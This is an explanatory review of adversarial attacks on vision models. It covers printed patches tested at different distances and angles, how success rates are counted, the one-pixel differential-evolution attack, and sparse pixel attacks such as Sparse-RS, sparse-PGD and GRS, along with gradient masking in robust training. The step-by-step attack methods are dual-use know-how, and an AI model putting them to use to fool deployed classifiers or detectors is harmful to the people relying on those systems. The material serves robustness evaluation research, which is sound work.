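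The attacker can reduce this loss by training the patch with only the colours the printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues compared such a patch with one trained on an evenly spaced set of colours, using simulated aerial photographs of vehicles. They attacked detectors and segmentation models, not classifiers. Over three repeats, the patch limited to printable colours did clearly better on three of the seven segmentation models, but worse on one other and on two of the four detectors. A limited palette therefore need not weaken an attack much if the attacker knows the limits in advance.

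A camera captures less of a patch's fine detail from farther away. In the main set-up of Shrestha and colleagues, the patch is 256 pixels wide and measures 2 metres across on the vehicle, but each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. Only about 36 camera pixels span the patch, so each one averages roughly seven patch pixels in each direction, which erases any part of the attack that depends on finer texture.

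Seen from 60 degrees off straight on, a flat patch appears half as wide, and its far edge looks smaller than its near edge. Light changes the brightness of the whole pattern, and a reflection can wash out part of it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measured some of these effects by testing a detector on 540 frames from a phone camera. The detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses objects or reports false ones, rose from 60 per cent right next to the patch to 85 per cent at 9 metres. The attack also weakened as the light grew stronger.

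Finally, the camera's software reconstructs colours from the raw sensor data, reduces noise, sharpens and compresses. According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), designers of earlier physical attacks assumed that the optics, sensor and processing would preserve the pattern. The paper used small differences in processing to build attacks on individual camera types. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites further evidence that the choice of camera can strongly affect whether a physical patch works, so a patch that works with one phone may not work with another.

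Brown and colleagues had not adapted their sticker's colours to a printer, which they suggest may explain its weak effect on the phone app. But the sticker also hadn't been trained against the app's model, and Pintor and colleagues' results show that targeted patches transfer poorly even without printing. The test can't separate the two causes. Brown and colleagues' advice to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright is about rotating it like a clock hand and doesn't cover viewing it from the side.

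### Printed patches in controlled tests

The most detailed recent test on a classifier comes from Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*. They printed targeted patches and attached them to seven objects: three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They designed each patch for one object and trained it from one view, with white-box access to a vision transformer. They took about 305 photographs per scene from different positions and counted how often the model gave the target label. They also ran the usual digital test, in which a program warps the patch to fit each view and pastes it into a clean picture.

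| Distance | Angle from straight on | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% |
| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% |
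| all photographs | | 45.26% | 51.72% |

Up close, the printed patch went from working in most photographs to almost never working as the camera moved to the side. The pasted patch did not decline in this way. The overall averages still differ by only 6 points, because the digital test overestimated the printed patch's success in close side views and underestimated it in most others. The average alone would therefore make pasting look like a good substitute for printing.

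The printed patch did best in side views at 1 to 3 metres, which doesn't fit the pattern. Yuan and Zhang don't explain why. The seven scenes may not be equally represented at every distance and angle, so an easy object could dominate that row of the table. The table is good evidence that the view matters a great deal, but it doesn't give a reliable rule for how success falls with angle.

Yuan and Zhang then built three-dimensional computer reconstructions of 59 other scenes, where they could place a virtual patch and move the viewpoint freely. Patches trained without random transformations hardly ever worked away from the original view. Training with changes of perspective, rotation and scale helped most, while training with only blur, noise and compression left success close to zero. Larger patches succeeded more often, but they also failed at steep angles and long distances. Turning the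 camera about its own line of sight mattered less than moving it to the side. Penalising unprintable colours made little difference to the patches' success, but the reconstructions did not simulate printing, so they cannot show how much printing would weaken a patch.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, report a higher success rate for traffic signs. Their patch is a thin ring along the edge of the sign, made separately for each sign. They printed pictures of the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. They cropped the photographs before giving them to the classifier. The attack succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time on the model it was made for and 43.3 to 51.7 per cent of the time on three others. All four models had correctly classified matching photographs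 of the unaltered signs, so ordinary mistakes can't account for these results.

The difference between 78 and 45 per cent is weak evidence that rings along the edge are better than ordinary patches. Ji and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, used a narrow range of views, and printed examples they had chosen because they transferred well between models. Success fell with distance even within 1.5 metres, but the prints were small, so it is hard to convert those distances to equivalent ones for full-size road signs.

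Shrestha and colleagues fixed printed decals to toy vehicles and photographed them from above, but the attack never succeeded. The test was too small to rule out success rates of up to 13.3 per cent, including the 12.1 per cent their simulation had predicted.

### How the counting changes the result

The same patches and model can give very different success rates, depending on what researchers count as a success. GoogLeNet misclassified 30 per cent of Pintor and colleagues' test photographs without a patch and 53 per cent with one. The success rate is 53 per cent if every wrong answer counts. It falls to about 33 per cent if researchers include only photographs that the model got right beforehand, assuming that the patch corrected no earlier mistakes. If only the target label counts as a success, the rate is 9 per cent.

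Cools and colleagues counted every missed person as a success for the patch, including those the model would have missed anyway. This matters little for the two Google models, which found 99.7 per cent of people without a patch. It could matter a lot for DINOv3, which found only 68.6 per cent in one test. At that rate, people the model would have missed anyway could account for almost half of the patch's 65 per cent success rate. The results also include a much higher clean accuracy for the same model, 94.2 per cent instead of 81, so the true share is unclear.

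Besides clean photographs, the experimenter needs a harmless control patch of the same size, like the toaster picture that Brown and colleagues used. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one of the trained patches made the detector RetinaNet miss 5.3 per cent of vehicles, but an ordinary printed design made it miss 3.4 per cent. On one segmentation model the gap was much wider, 66.7 against 17.3 per cent. Such controls matter more as distance increases. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), a detector became worse at finding cut-out figures of people as the camera moved away, even with no patch or a random one, and the trained patches added less and less to this effect.

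The number of attempts also matters, as the best-position figures in PatchMap show. *CAAP* (2026), a study of printed patches on palmprint recognition, counted a targeted attack as successful if at least one of 20 photographs produced the chosen identity. If each photograph had an independent 5 per cent chance, the attack would succeed 64 per cent of the time under this rule. The rule suits a scanner that allows unlimited attempts, but it greatly overstates the risk for one that locks after three, where the same patch would succeed 14 per cent of the time.

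## The one-pixel attack

A patch overwrites thousands of pixels so that it still works when the scene changes. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues targets a single image file and changes one pixel by any amount. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) had already shown that pushing one randomly chosen pixel to an extreme value could change a network's label, but it allowed values outside the range of a real image. The paper used the single pixel only as a starting point for an attack on about 30 pixels. Su and colleagues replaced the random choice with a search and measured how often one pixel was enough.

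### Evolving a pixel

The attacker must find five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. Su and colleagues search for them with differential evolution, an optimisation method that improves a population of candidates over many generations. The program starts with 400 candidates at random positions, with colour values drawn from a normal distribution centred on 128, the middle of the scale from 0 to 255. It applies each candidate to a fresh copy of the image, runs the network on that copy and records the probability of the target class as the candidate's score.

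Every generation produces 400 children, one to compete with each existing candidate. To make a child, the program picks three candidates at random and combines them:

child = x_r1 + F · (x_r2 − x_r3)

Here x_r1, x_r2 and x_r3 are the three candidates and F is a scale factor, which Su and colleagues set to 0.5. For a picture of a cat, one such draw might look like this:

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
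|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| Candidate r2 | 18 | 9 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| Candidate r3 | 10 | 13 | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| Half of r2 − r3 | 4 | −2 | 80 | 10 | −20 |
| Child | 16 | 18 | 280 | 50 | 70 |

An image file can't store a red value of 280, so the program reduces it to 255. The child is now a bright red pixel at column 16, row 18. Suppose the target is "dog", and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 12 per cent when the image is changed by the candidate that this child competes with. If the child raises the probability to 15 per cent, it replaces that candidate. If the probability with the child is only 10 per cent, the program discards the child.

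The differences between candidates set the size of the search's steps. Early on, the candidates are scattered over the whole image, so the steps are large. Once many candidates have gathered around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Because each child competes with only one candidate, a single good solution can't quickly take over the population. A follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), contrasts this with evolutionary methods that rank the whole population, where the best few candidates and their offspring may soon dominate.

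Both papers print the formula with a plus sign, x_r2 + x_r3, which is almost certainly a misprint. The 2018 paper describes the term in words as a difference, and standard differential evolution subtracts. Adding would also make little sense. The three candidates above would produce a child at column 26, row 31 with a red value of 370. On average, children's coordinates would be twice those of the candidates they came from, so the population would drift towards the bottom right corner and out of the picture.

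The search runs for at most 100 generations. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, it stops early once the target class's probability passes 50 per cent. In an untargeted attack on ImageNet, the search minimises the true class's probability and stops early once it falls below 5 per cent.

### Why the attack needs probabilities

With 400 children in each of 100 generations, the attacker runs the network at most about 40,000 times. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256 × 256 × 256, or about 16.8 million, colours, so there are about 17.2 billion possible one-pixel changes. The search tries at most about one in 430,000 of them. On the three CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues attacked first, it needed an average of only 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations.

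Such a sparse search depends on small differences in score, like the one between 12 and 15 per cent in the example above. The label is "cat" in both cases, so an attacker who saw only the label would have no basis for selection until a child happened to change the label, and the search would be little better than guessing.

Su and colleagues call this kind of access "semi-black-box", and Brown and colleagues were wrong to describe the attack as white-box. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it can work on models that have none. This also suits the problem, since a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while this attack makes one large change and must also find which pixel to alter.

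### Two sets of CIFAR-10 results

The best-known success rates for the one-pixel attack come from an unusual set of images. For each network, Su and colleagues took 500 pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Many of the 300,000 images in that set are altered. Su and colleagues found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with a few random bad pixels. Kaggle has not released the method behind these alterations. The researchers also kept images that the networks already misclassified.

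They later repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only images that the networks classified correctly. The success rates were much lower:

| Network | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, targeted | Original, untargeted | Original, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 3.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 23.2% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 6.0% |

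Misclassified images can explain only a small part of the gap. Before any attack, the networks classified 85 to 88 per cent of the Kaggle images correctly. Even if every misclassified image had counted as a success, the attack would still have worked on about 57 to 69 per cent of the correctly classified ones. The method of counting untargeted successes doesn't matter much either. On the original images, Su and colleagues counted them both from a direct untargeted search and from nine targeted attacks per image, and the results differed by at most about 3 percentage points.

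The main cause is most likely the alterations to the Kaggle images. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were harder to fool on the original images because they classified those images more accurately and confidently. However, the researchers also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, which may have affected the comparison.

The success rates for targeted attacks on the original images may be somewhat too low because Su and colleagues cut the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations, or 15,000 evaluations, to save time. They reasoned that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded early, but by their own figures those attacks took about 15,000 evaluations on average, and 20,000 on VGG16.

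Later papers still present the Kaggle figures as ordinary CIFAR-10 results. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), a paper on backdoor attacks, gives a success rate of 67.9 per cent. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies, gives "up to 68%" in one place and 63 to 71 per cent in another. For clean images that the network classifies correctly, 23 to 35 per cent is the better estimate.

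### Random pixels and extra pixels

Su and colleagues also tested how much differential evolution contributes by trying random pixels with random colours on the Kaggle images. This changed the label for 49.7 per cent of images on the all-convolutional network, 41.7 per cent on Network in Network and 15.6 per cent on VGG16. Pixels chosen by differential evolution did better by 19, 31 and 48 percentage points respectively. Random guessing doesn't need the network's probabilities, so these figures also roughly show what a one-pixel attacker could do with only the label.

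The random search results are hard to judge because the paper describes the experiment inconsistently. It reports 100 random attempts per image, but also says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, twice the maximum for differential evolution. If 100 random guesses were enough to change almost half the labels, harmful pixels must be extremely common in these images, but if the search made 80,000 guesses, they could be quite rare.

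Random search's true success rate against VGG16 may be close to zero. It succeeded on 15.6 per cent of the Kaggle images, but the network misclassified 14.6 per cent without an attack, and Su and colleagues don't make clear whether they counted those images as successes.

Changing three pixels instead of one raised untargeted success on the all-convolutional network from 68.7 to 86.5 per cent, and targeted success from 19.8 to 40.6 per cent. With five pixels, the rates were 86.3 and 44 per cent. The small difference between three and five pixels may not mean much, because the five-pixel test is described in the paper's text as using the same network, but in the caption of the results table as using Network in Network. All of these figures come from the Kaggle images.

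Changing more pixels can also make the attack harder to see. The one-pixel attack moved each colour value of its pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, depending on the CIFAR-10 network, which can make the pixel conspicuous in a small picture. In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues allowed five pixels but added to the score a penalty for large colour changes. The average shift fell to between 15 and 25 levels, and the attack succeeded on 56 to 78 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network and the value of F. Later attacks that change more pixels use stronger search methods.

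### Larger images

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classified only 57 per cent of images correctly before the attack. They changed one pixel in each of 150 images of 227 by 227 pixels, and AlexNet mislabelled 24 of them, or about 16 per cent. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 23 per cent. AlexNet gave the wrong labels an average probability of only 23 per cent, which could still be the highest because the other 999 classes shared the rest.

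A picture of this size has 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, but Su and colleagues kept the same limit on evaluations. The lower success rate could therefore mean that single pixels matter less in larger pictures, that the search missed more of the pixels that do matter, or both. They also resized each photograph before attacking it, so the changed pixel itself was never resized.

### Why one pixel can be enough

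A colour image from CIFAR-10 is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each of its colour values. Changing the red value of one pixel moves the point parallel to one axis, and changing all three of the pixel's colour values moves it within a three-dimensional slice. Every image has 1,024 such slices through it, one for each pixel, and the attack looks for a point in any of them where the classifier's label changes.

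A one-pixel change is small only in the number of pixels it affects. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an average shift of 123 levels in each colour is about 0.48, which gives an L2 distance of at least 0.83. Changing every value of the same picture by 0.007, the step that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, gives an L2 distance of 0.39. Changing one pixel can move an image by at most √3, or about 1.73, which happens when all three colour values go from one end of the scale to the other. If a one-pixel attack succeeds, the original image must therefore have been within 1.73 of a decision boundary.

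Several results fit the idea that vulnerable images lie close to a boundary. Su and colleagues could turn cats into dogs much more easily than into cars, and most pairs of classes were about equally vulnerable in both directions. Images that they could push into one wrong class could often be pushed into others too. Among the exceptions, ships in the original images often became aeroplanes, but aeroplanes seldom became ships. One picture of a dog could be turned into any of the other nine classes, and the classifier gave each a probability of almost 100 per cent, which seems to be more than a slight move across a nearby boundary.

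The one-pixel results are compatible with the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. Su and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on this explanation, because accumulation might not be necessary if one pixel is enough. But a linear model also responds to one large change in an influential input. The fast gradient sign method, which spreads small changes across the image, is also much more reliable. Su and colleagues quote success rates for it of 91 per cent on VGG16 and 94 per cent on Network in Network, compared with 31 and 35 per cent for one pixel.

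### Following the change through the network

A changed pixel still has to affect the network's final layers. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced its influence with what they call propagation maps. They ran a network on the original image and on the attacked one, and compared the feature maps, the grids of values that the filters in each layer produce. For layer i, the propagation map is

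PM_i = max_k (FM_i,k − FM′_i,k)

FM_i,k is the feature map that filter k produces from the original image, and FM′_i,k is the one it produces from the attacked image. At each position, the difference map shows the largest difference between the two across all filters. A second version uses the average difference instead.

In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between the original and attacked images' feature maps started as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer of one successful attack, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and in places it was nearly as large as the highest value in the original map. Some spreading is inevitable in a convolutional network. A 3-by-3 filter combines nine neighbouring values, so one changed pixel can affect nine positions after the first layer, 25 after the second and 49 after the third.

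However, in many failed attacks the change spread just as much. In one failed attack it faded almost completely before the last layer, but in another it remained as strong as in a successful attack, and the probability of the correct class fell from 99 to 52 per cent, not quite enough to change the label. In a third it also spread strongly, yet the probability fell by only one percentage point. Vargas and Su averaged the maps over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. The two averages looked very similar, except that failed attacks tended to start farther from the centre of the picture and to spread more evenly. Propagation maps show how changing a single pixel can affect the output, but they don't predict which pixels will change the label.

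Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They took each successful attack and applied the same change to another pixel:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The first row gives the success rate over 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the other two rows give the share of successful attacks that still worked after the pixel was moved. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is the receptive field, the small area of the image that a unit in the network responds to, rather than the individual pixel. The sharp difference between the results for adjacent and random pixels supports this, but about two thirds of the attacks failed when the pixel moved by a single step.

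The colour also has to suit the position. In 2018, Su and colleagues tried letting children inherit one candidate's position and another's colours, which would help if some pixels were vulnerable to many colours or some colours worked in many places. This change made almost no difference to the success rate.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, separated each picture into foreground and background and searched for harmful pixels in only one region at a time. They could change labels by altering pixels in either region, but the foreground was far more vulnerable. This is consistent with the tendency of successful attacks to start near the centre, where the main object usually is.

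### Newer tests

The attack is much less effective against a more accurate network that classifies larger images. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran it on eight versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Seven had learned their features from unlabelled images and one from labelled images. The attack lowered accuracy by only 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points, so roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the correct classifications became wrong. The version trained with labels lost the most, falling from 76.1 to 73.3 per cent. These losses are lower bounds, since a longer search might find pixels that this one missed.

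In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared differential evolution with a white-box method and report that differential evolution can miss a great deal. Their program runs the network on a real image and records the comparisons the network makes, such as which of two numbers is larger, as formulas that contain the unknown pixel value. A solver then looks for a pixel value that would reverse one of these comparisons, starting with those linked to the most influential parts of the network. The program checks whether the new image gets a different label.

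Hong and colleagues gave each method 15 minutes per image and used the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, including any that the model misclassified. They counted every change from the model's original label:

| Model | Differential evolution | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, two layers | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 85 |
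| VGG16 | 33 | 75 |

The result for differential evolution on VGG16 is close to the 31.4 per cent that Su and colleagues found on the original test set. Differential evolution rarely succeeded on the transformers, but the solver changed four to twelve times as many labels on the same images. A low success rate for the one-pixel attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

The solver's figures also call for some caution. Hong and colleagues let it change only one of the 3,072 values in an image, so "one pixel" here means a single colour value. An image file can store only 256 levels for that value, so an attacker could try them all. Yet when Hong and colleagues put random values in a position chosen for its influence on the two-layer transformer, only 1 to 5 per cent of attempts changed the label. The successful values may occupy very narrow ranges. Because the solver can pick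 any number between 0 and 1, some of its attacks might disappear when a program rounds the value to save the image. Hong and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to stored images.

Their transformers are also tiny, with fewer than 400,000 parameters each, so the results are weak evidence about full-size vision transformers. Morshed and colleagues found that almost all published evidence concerns older convolutional networks, often tested on small or simple images. Virtually none of the studies they reviewed had run standardised tests on vision transformers. They warn against treating this lack of tests as evidence that newer models are more or less vulnerable.

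## Searches over several pixels or small shapes

A one-pixel attacker searches for five numbers. An attacker who may change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture must choose 20 positions out of 1,024, which can be done in more than 10^41 ways, even before choosing colours. Most attacks on this larger problem start with a set of k pixels and a colour for each, then repeatedly propose a change and decide whether to keep it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses this description to explain why the leading attacks fail on different models.

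### Random swaps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search. It picks k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1, the ends of the scale, so every changed pixel has one of eight colours. It then restores some of these pixels, changes the same number of new ones, and queries the model. It keeps the swap only if the loss falls.

In an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. For an image of a cat, logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog" give a margin of 1.0, and the model misclassifies the image once the margin is negative. The attacker can also calculate the margin from probabilities, because differences between log probabilities equal differences between logits. The attack therefore needs the model's scores, not just its predicted label.

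The program swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it starts with seven or eight, drops to four after 50 queries, and swaps one at a time from about the 4,000th query.

Changing 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, or 0.1 per cent of the image, fooled VGG-16 on 97.6 per cent of correctly classified photographs and ResNet-50 on 94.6 per cent. The attack on ResNet-50 took a median of 150 queries. With 150 pixels, the attack succeeded on every photograph. Targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 150 pixels succeeded on 95.6 per cent of photographs, but took about 14,500 queries on average.

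Sparse-RS even beat the white-box attacks that Croce and colleagues compared it with. With up to 50 pixels changed, ResNet-50's error rate was 95.8 per cent under Sparse-RS and 81.2 per cent under PGD₀, the best of the gradient attacks that limit how many whole pixels change. (Both figures include photographs that the model misclassified without any attack.) An attacker who can see the gradient should be able to do at least as well as one who can't, so PGD₀'s way of using it was evidently poor.

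### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps, moving the image back within the permitted distance after each one. This works well for an L-infinity limit. When the limit is k changed pixels, however, moving back means discarding the changes to all but k pixels, which can undo what the step achieved.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) avoids some of this trouble by splitting the attack into a colour change for every pixel and a mask that selects k pixels. The attack updates the colours by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The mask is a yes-or-no choice for each pixel, which a gradient can't adjust, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, moves the scores along the gradient, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

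Suppose k is 2 and four pixels have scores of 2.1, 1.7, 1.6 and 0.4. The mask selects the pixels with scores of 2.1 and 1.7. Raising the 1.6 to 1.65 doesn't change the mask, but raising it to 1.75 makes that pixel replace the one with 1.7. Because small changes to the scores often leave the mask the same, the search can get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the model still classifies the image correctly, the program draws new random scores.

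Sparse-PGD needs white-box access and comes in two versions. The projected version updates only the colours of the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates every pixel's colour, so a pixel already has a promising colour when the mask selects it. Both versions accept every step, even if the loss doesn't improve.

### Why evaluators run both

Sparse-PGD makes progress in few steps, which makes it suitable for adversarial training, where every batch of images has to be attacked afresh. Zhong and Liu allowed 20 steps per batch, too few for Sparse-RS to achieve much. They used sparse-PGD to train two CIFAR-10 models. One, sAT, was trained on the attacked images. Training for the other, sTRADES, also penalised differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

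sTRADES classified 89.8 per cent of clean images correctly. With 20 pixels changed, its robust accuracy was still 82 to 85 per cent against sparse-PGD, but only 61.8 per cent against Sparse-RS. For sAT, robust accuracy was about 75 per cent against sparse-PGD and about 36 per cent against Sparse-RS.

This is gradient masking, in which harmful changes still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. Training against a gradient-based attack can reward a model for having a misleading gradient as well as for being hard to fool. A developer who tested sTRADES only with the attack used in training would overstate its robust accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

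Yet Sparse-RS isn't always the stronger test. On one model trained against L2 changes, it left 12.7 per cent of images correctly classified, while the two versions of sparse-PGD left 9.1 and 8.5 per cent. Zhong and Liu therefore combined all three searches in sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after all three.

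The ensemble requires a lot of computation. A backward pass through a network takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so each step of sparse-PGD is equivalent to three forward passes, while each Sparse-RS query takes one. An image that no attack in the ensemble fools requires the equivalent of seven forward passes per step of the budget.

### Accepting only improvements

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes much of the difference between these attacks to the acceptance rule. Its example is an imaginary picture of N = 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker may change k = 20 pixels and needs 10 of those 20 to be helpful. Each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and the gradient doesn't show which pixels are helpful.

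Consider a search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. If its set already contains j helpful pixels, a swap improves the set when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels outside. The probability of that is

p_j = (20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

With no helpful pixels in the set, p_0 is about 1 in 20, so the search needs about 20 steps to find one. With nine in the set, it needs about 45 steps to find the tenth. Summing 1/p_j for j from 0 to 9 gives about 300 steps to find all ten. Croce and colleagues had derived a sum of the same form for random search on a linear classifier.

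A search that accepts every step keeps nothing it has gained. If its choices are unrelated to the helpful pixels, each set it tries contains at least 10 of them with a probability of at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−8

C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels from 20. At best, this search succeeds about once in 70 million steps.

The case exaggerates the weakness of sparse-PGD, because real gradients usually carry some information. The case also assumes that the effects of pixels add up, which is more realistic. In the paper's measurements, the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing the other.

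### What the gradient can predict

A gradient is the slope at the current image, so it predicts the effects of small changes best. Changing a pixel from black to white is the largest change that pixel allows. Suppose brightening a pixel by v changes the margin by −0.2v + 0.5v², which has a slope of −0.2 at v = 0. The gradient predicts that brightening the pixel by 0.01 will lower the margin by 0.002, which is almost exactly right. It predicts that brightening the pixel by 1 will lower the margin by 0.2, but the margin rises by 0.3.

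For a pixel with C colour values, the paper proves that the prediction can be wrong by up to λC/2, where λ measures how quickly the slope changes. To test the predictions without estimating λ, the experimenters stopped searches partway and compared the predicted effect of adding each pixel with the real one. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two of the ImageNet models, adding pixels from the top 0.1 per cent of the gradient's ranking made the attack slightly worse on average.

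The gradient was better at ranking pixels already changed and at choosing a new pixel's colour. On four robust ImageNet models, its ranking of which changed pixels contributed least to the attack correlated with the true ranking at 0.63 to 0.65. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, its sign gave the best of the eight extreme colours for a new pixel 26 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

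Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) uses these measurements as follows:

1. It scores each unchanged pixel by how far the gradient predicts it could lower the margin, and draws pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high scores.
2. It draws the same number of pixels to remove, with a strong preference for those that seem to contribute least.
3. It gives each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's sign indicates.
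4. It runs the model and keeps the swap only if the margin falls.
5. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again.

GRS applies these preferences by drawing each pixel with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. For additions T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals T is 1, which makes such a pixel 7.4 times as likely. When the gradient is misleading, GRS wastes queries on bad proposals but never moves to a worse image.

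### How GRS compares

The experimenters tested GRS on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations (12 models, one of them with two pixel limits) and on five ImageNet models. Every attack had 10,000 steps. The table gives robust accuracy in a selection of these tests, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Model | Pixels changed | Better sparse-PGD run | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
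| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity changes (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
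| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

In 17 of the 18 settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in the ensemble, and either beat the whole ensemble or came within one percentage point of it. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, the Sehwag model. It uses three units per step instead of up to seven, and on CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5 times as fast as the three attacks run in full.

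Making GRS accept every proposal left 9 to 29 percentage points more images unbroken, a much larger effect than any other change tested. This supports the emphasis on acceptance, but it doesn't measure what sparse-PGD loses by accepting everything, because GRS makes large random swaps, which are much riskier to accept blindly than small steps along a gradient. On the Gowal model, GRS with blind acceptance left 26.1 per cent of images unbroken, compared with 9.4 per cent for sparse-PGD.

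The results for sAT and sTRADES suggest that training against sparse attacks gives real protection, but much less than tests with sparse-PGD indicate. When GRS changed 20 pixels, the two models still classified 35 and 58 per cent of images correctly, compared with 3 to 12 per cent for the nine CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 or L-infinity changes. The protection also weakens as the attacker changes more pixels. An earlier version of GRS cut sAT's robust accuracy to 71 per cent with five pixels, 57 per cent with ten and 20 per cent with thirty, although the model had trained against attacks that changed 120 pixels.

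Even these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, which falls to 56.3 per cent for sTRADES and 31.9 per cent for sAT if an image counts as broken when either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack breaks it. The paper also does not explain why GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, even though the gradient's rankings are worse than random there.

GRS needs white-box access, so it is mainly useful for testing a model whose weights the evaluator has. An attacker who gets only scores from a remote service still needs a method like Sparse-RS.

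### One square instead of scattered pixels

Training against scattered pixel changes helps much less when the attacker changes about the same number of pixels in one block. Zhong and Liu trained an ImageNet model on scattered changes, and its robust accuracy was 61.2 per cent when 200 scattered pixels changed. Against a single square of 14 by 14 pixels (196 pixels), its robust accuracy was 14.6 per cent. A model trained on such squares reached 39.6 per cent against them.

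For ordinary models, the square is the harder attack. Croce and colleagues adapted Sparse-RS to a single square and called the result Patch-RS. It starts with a patch made of randomly placed coloured squares. Most steps recolour a smaller square inside the patch, but every fifth step (every tenth in targeted attacks) tries moving the patch. Both kinds of change get smaller over time, and the program keeps a change only if it improves the attack.

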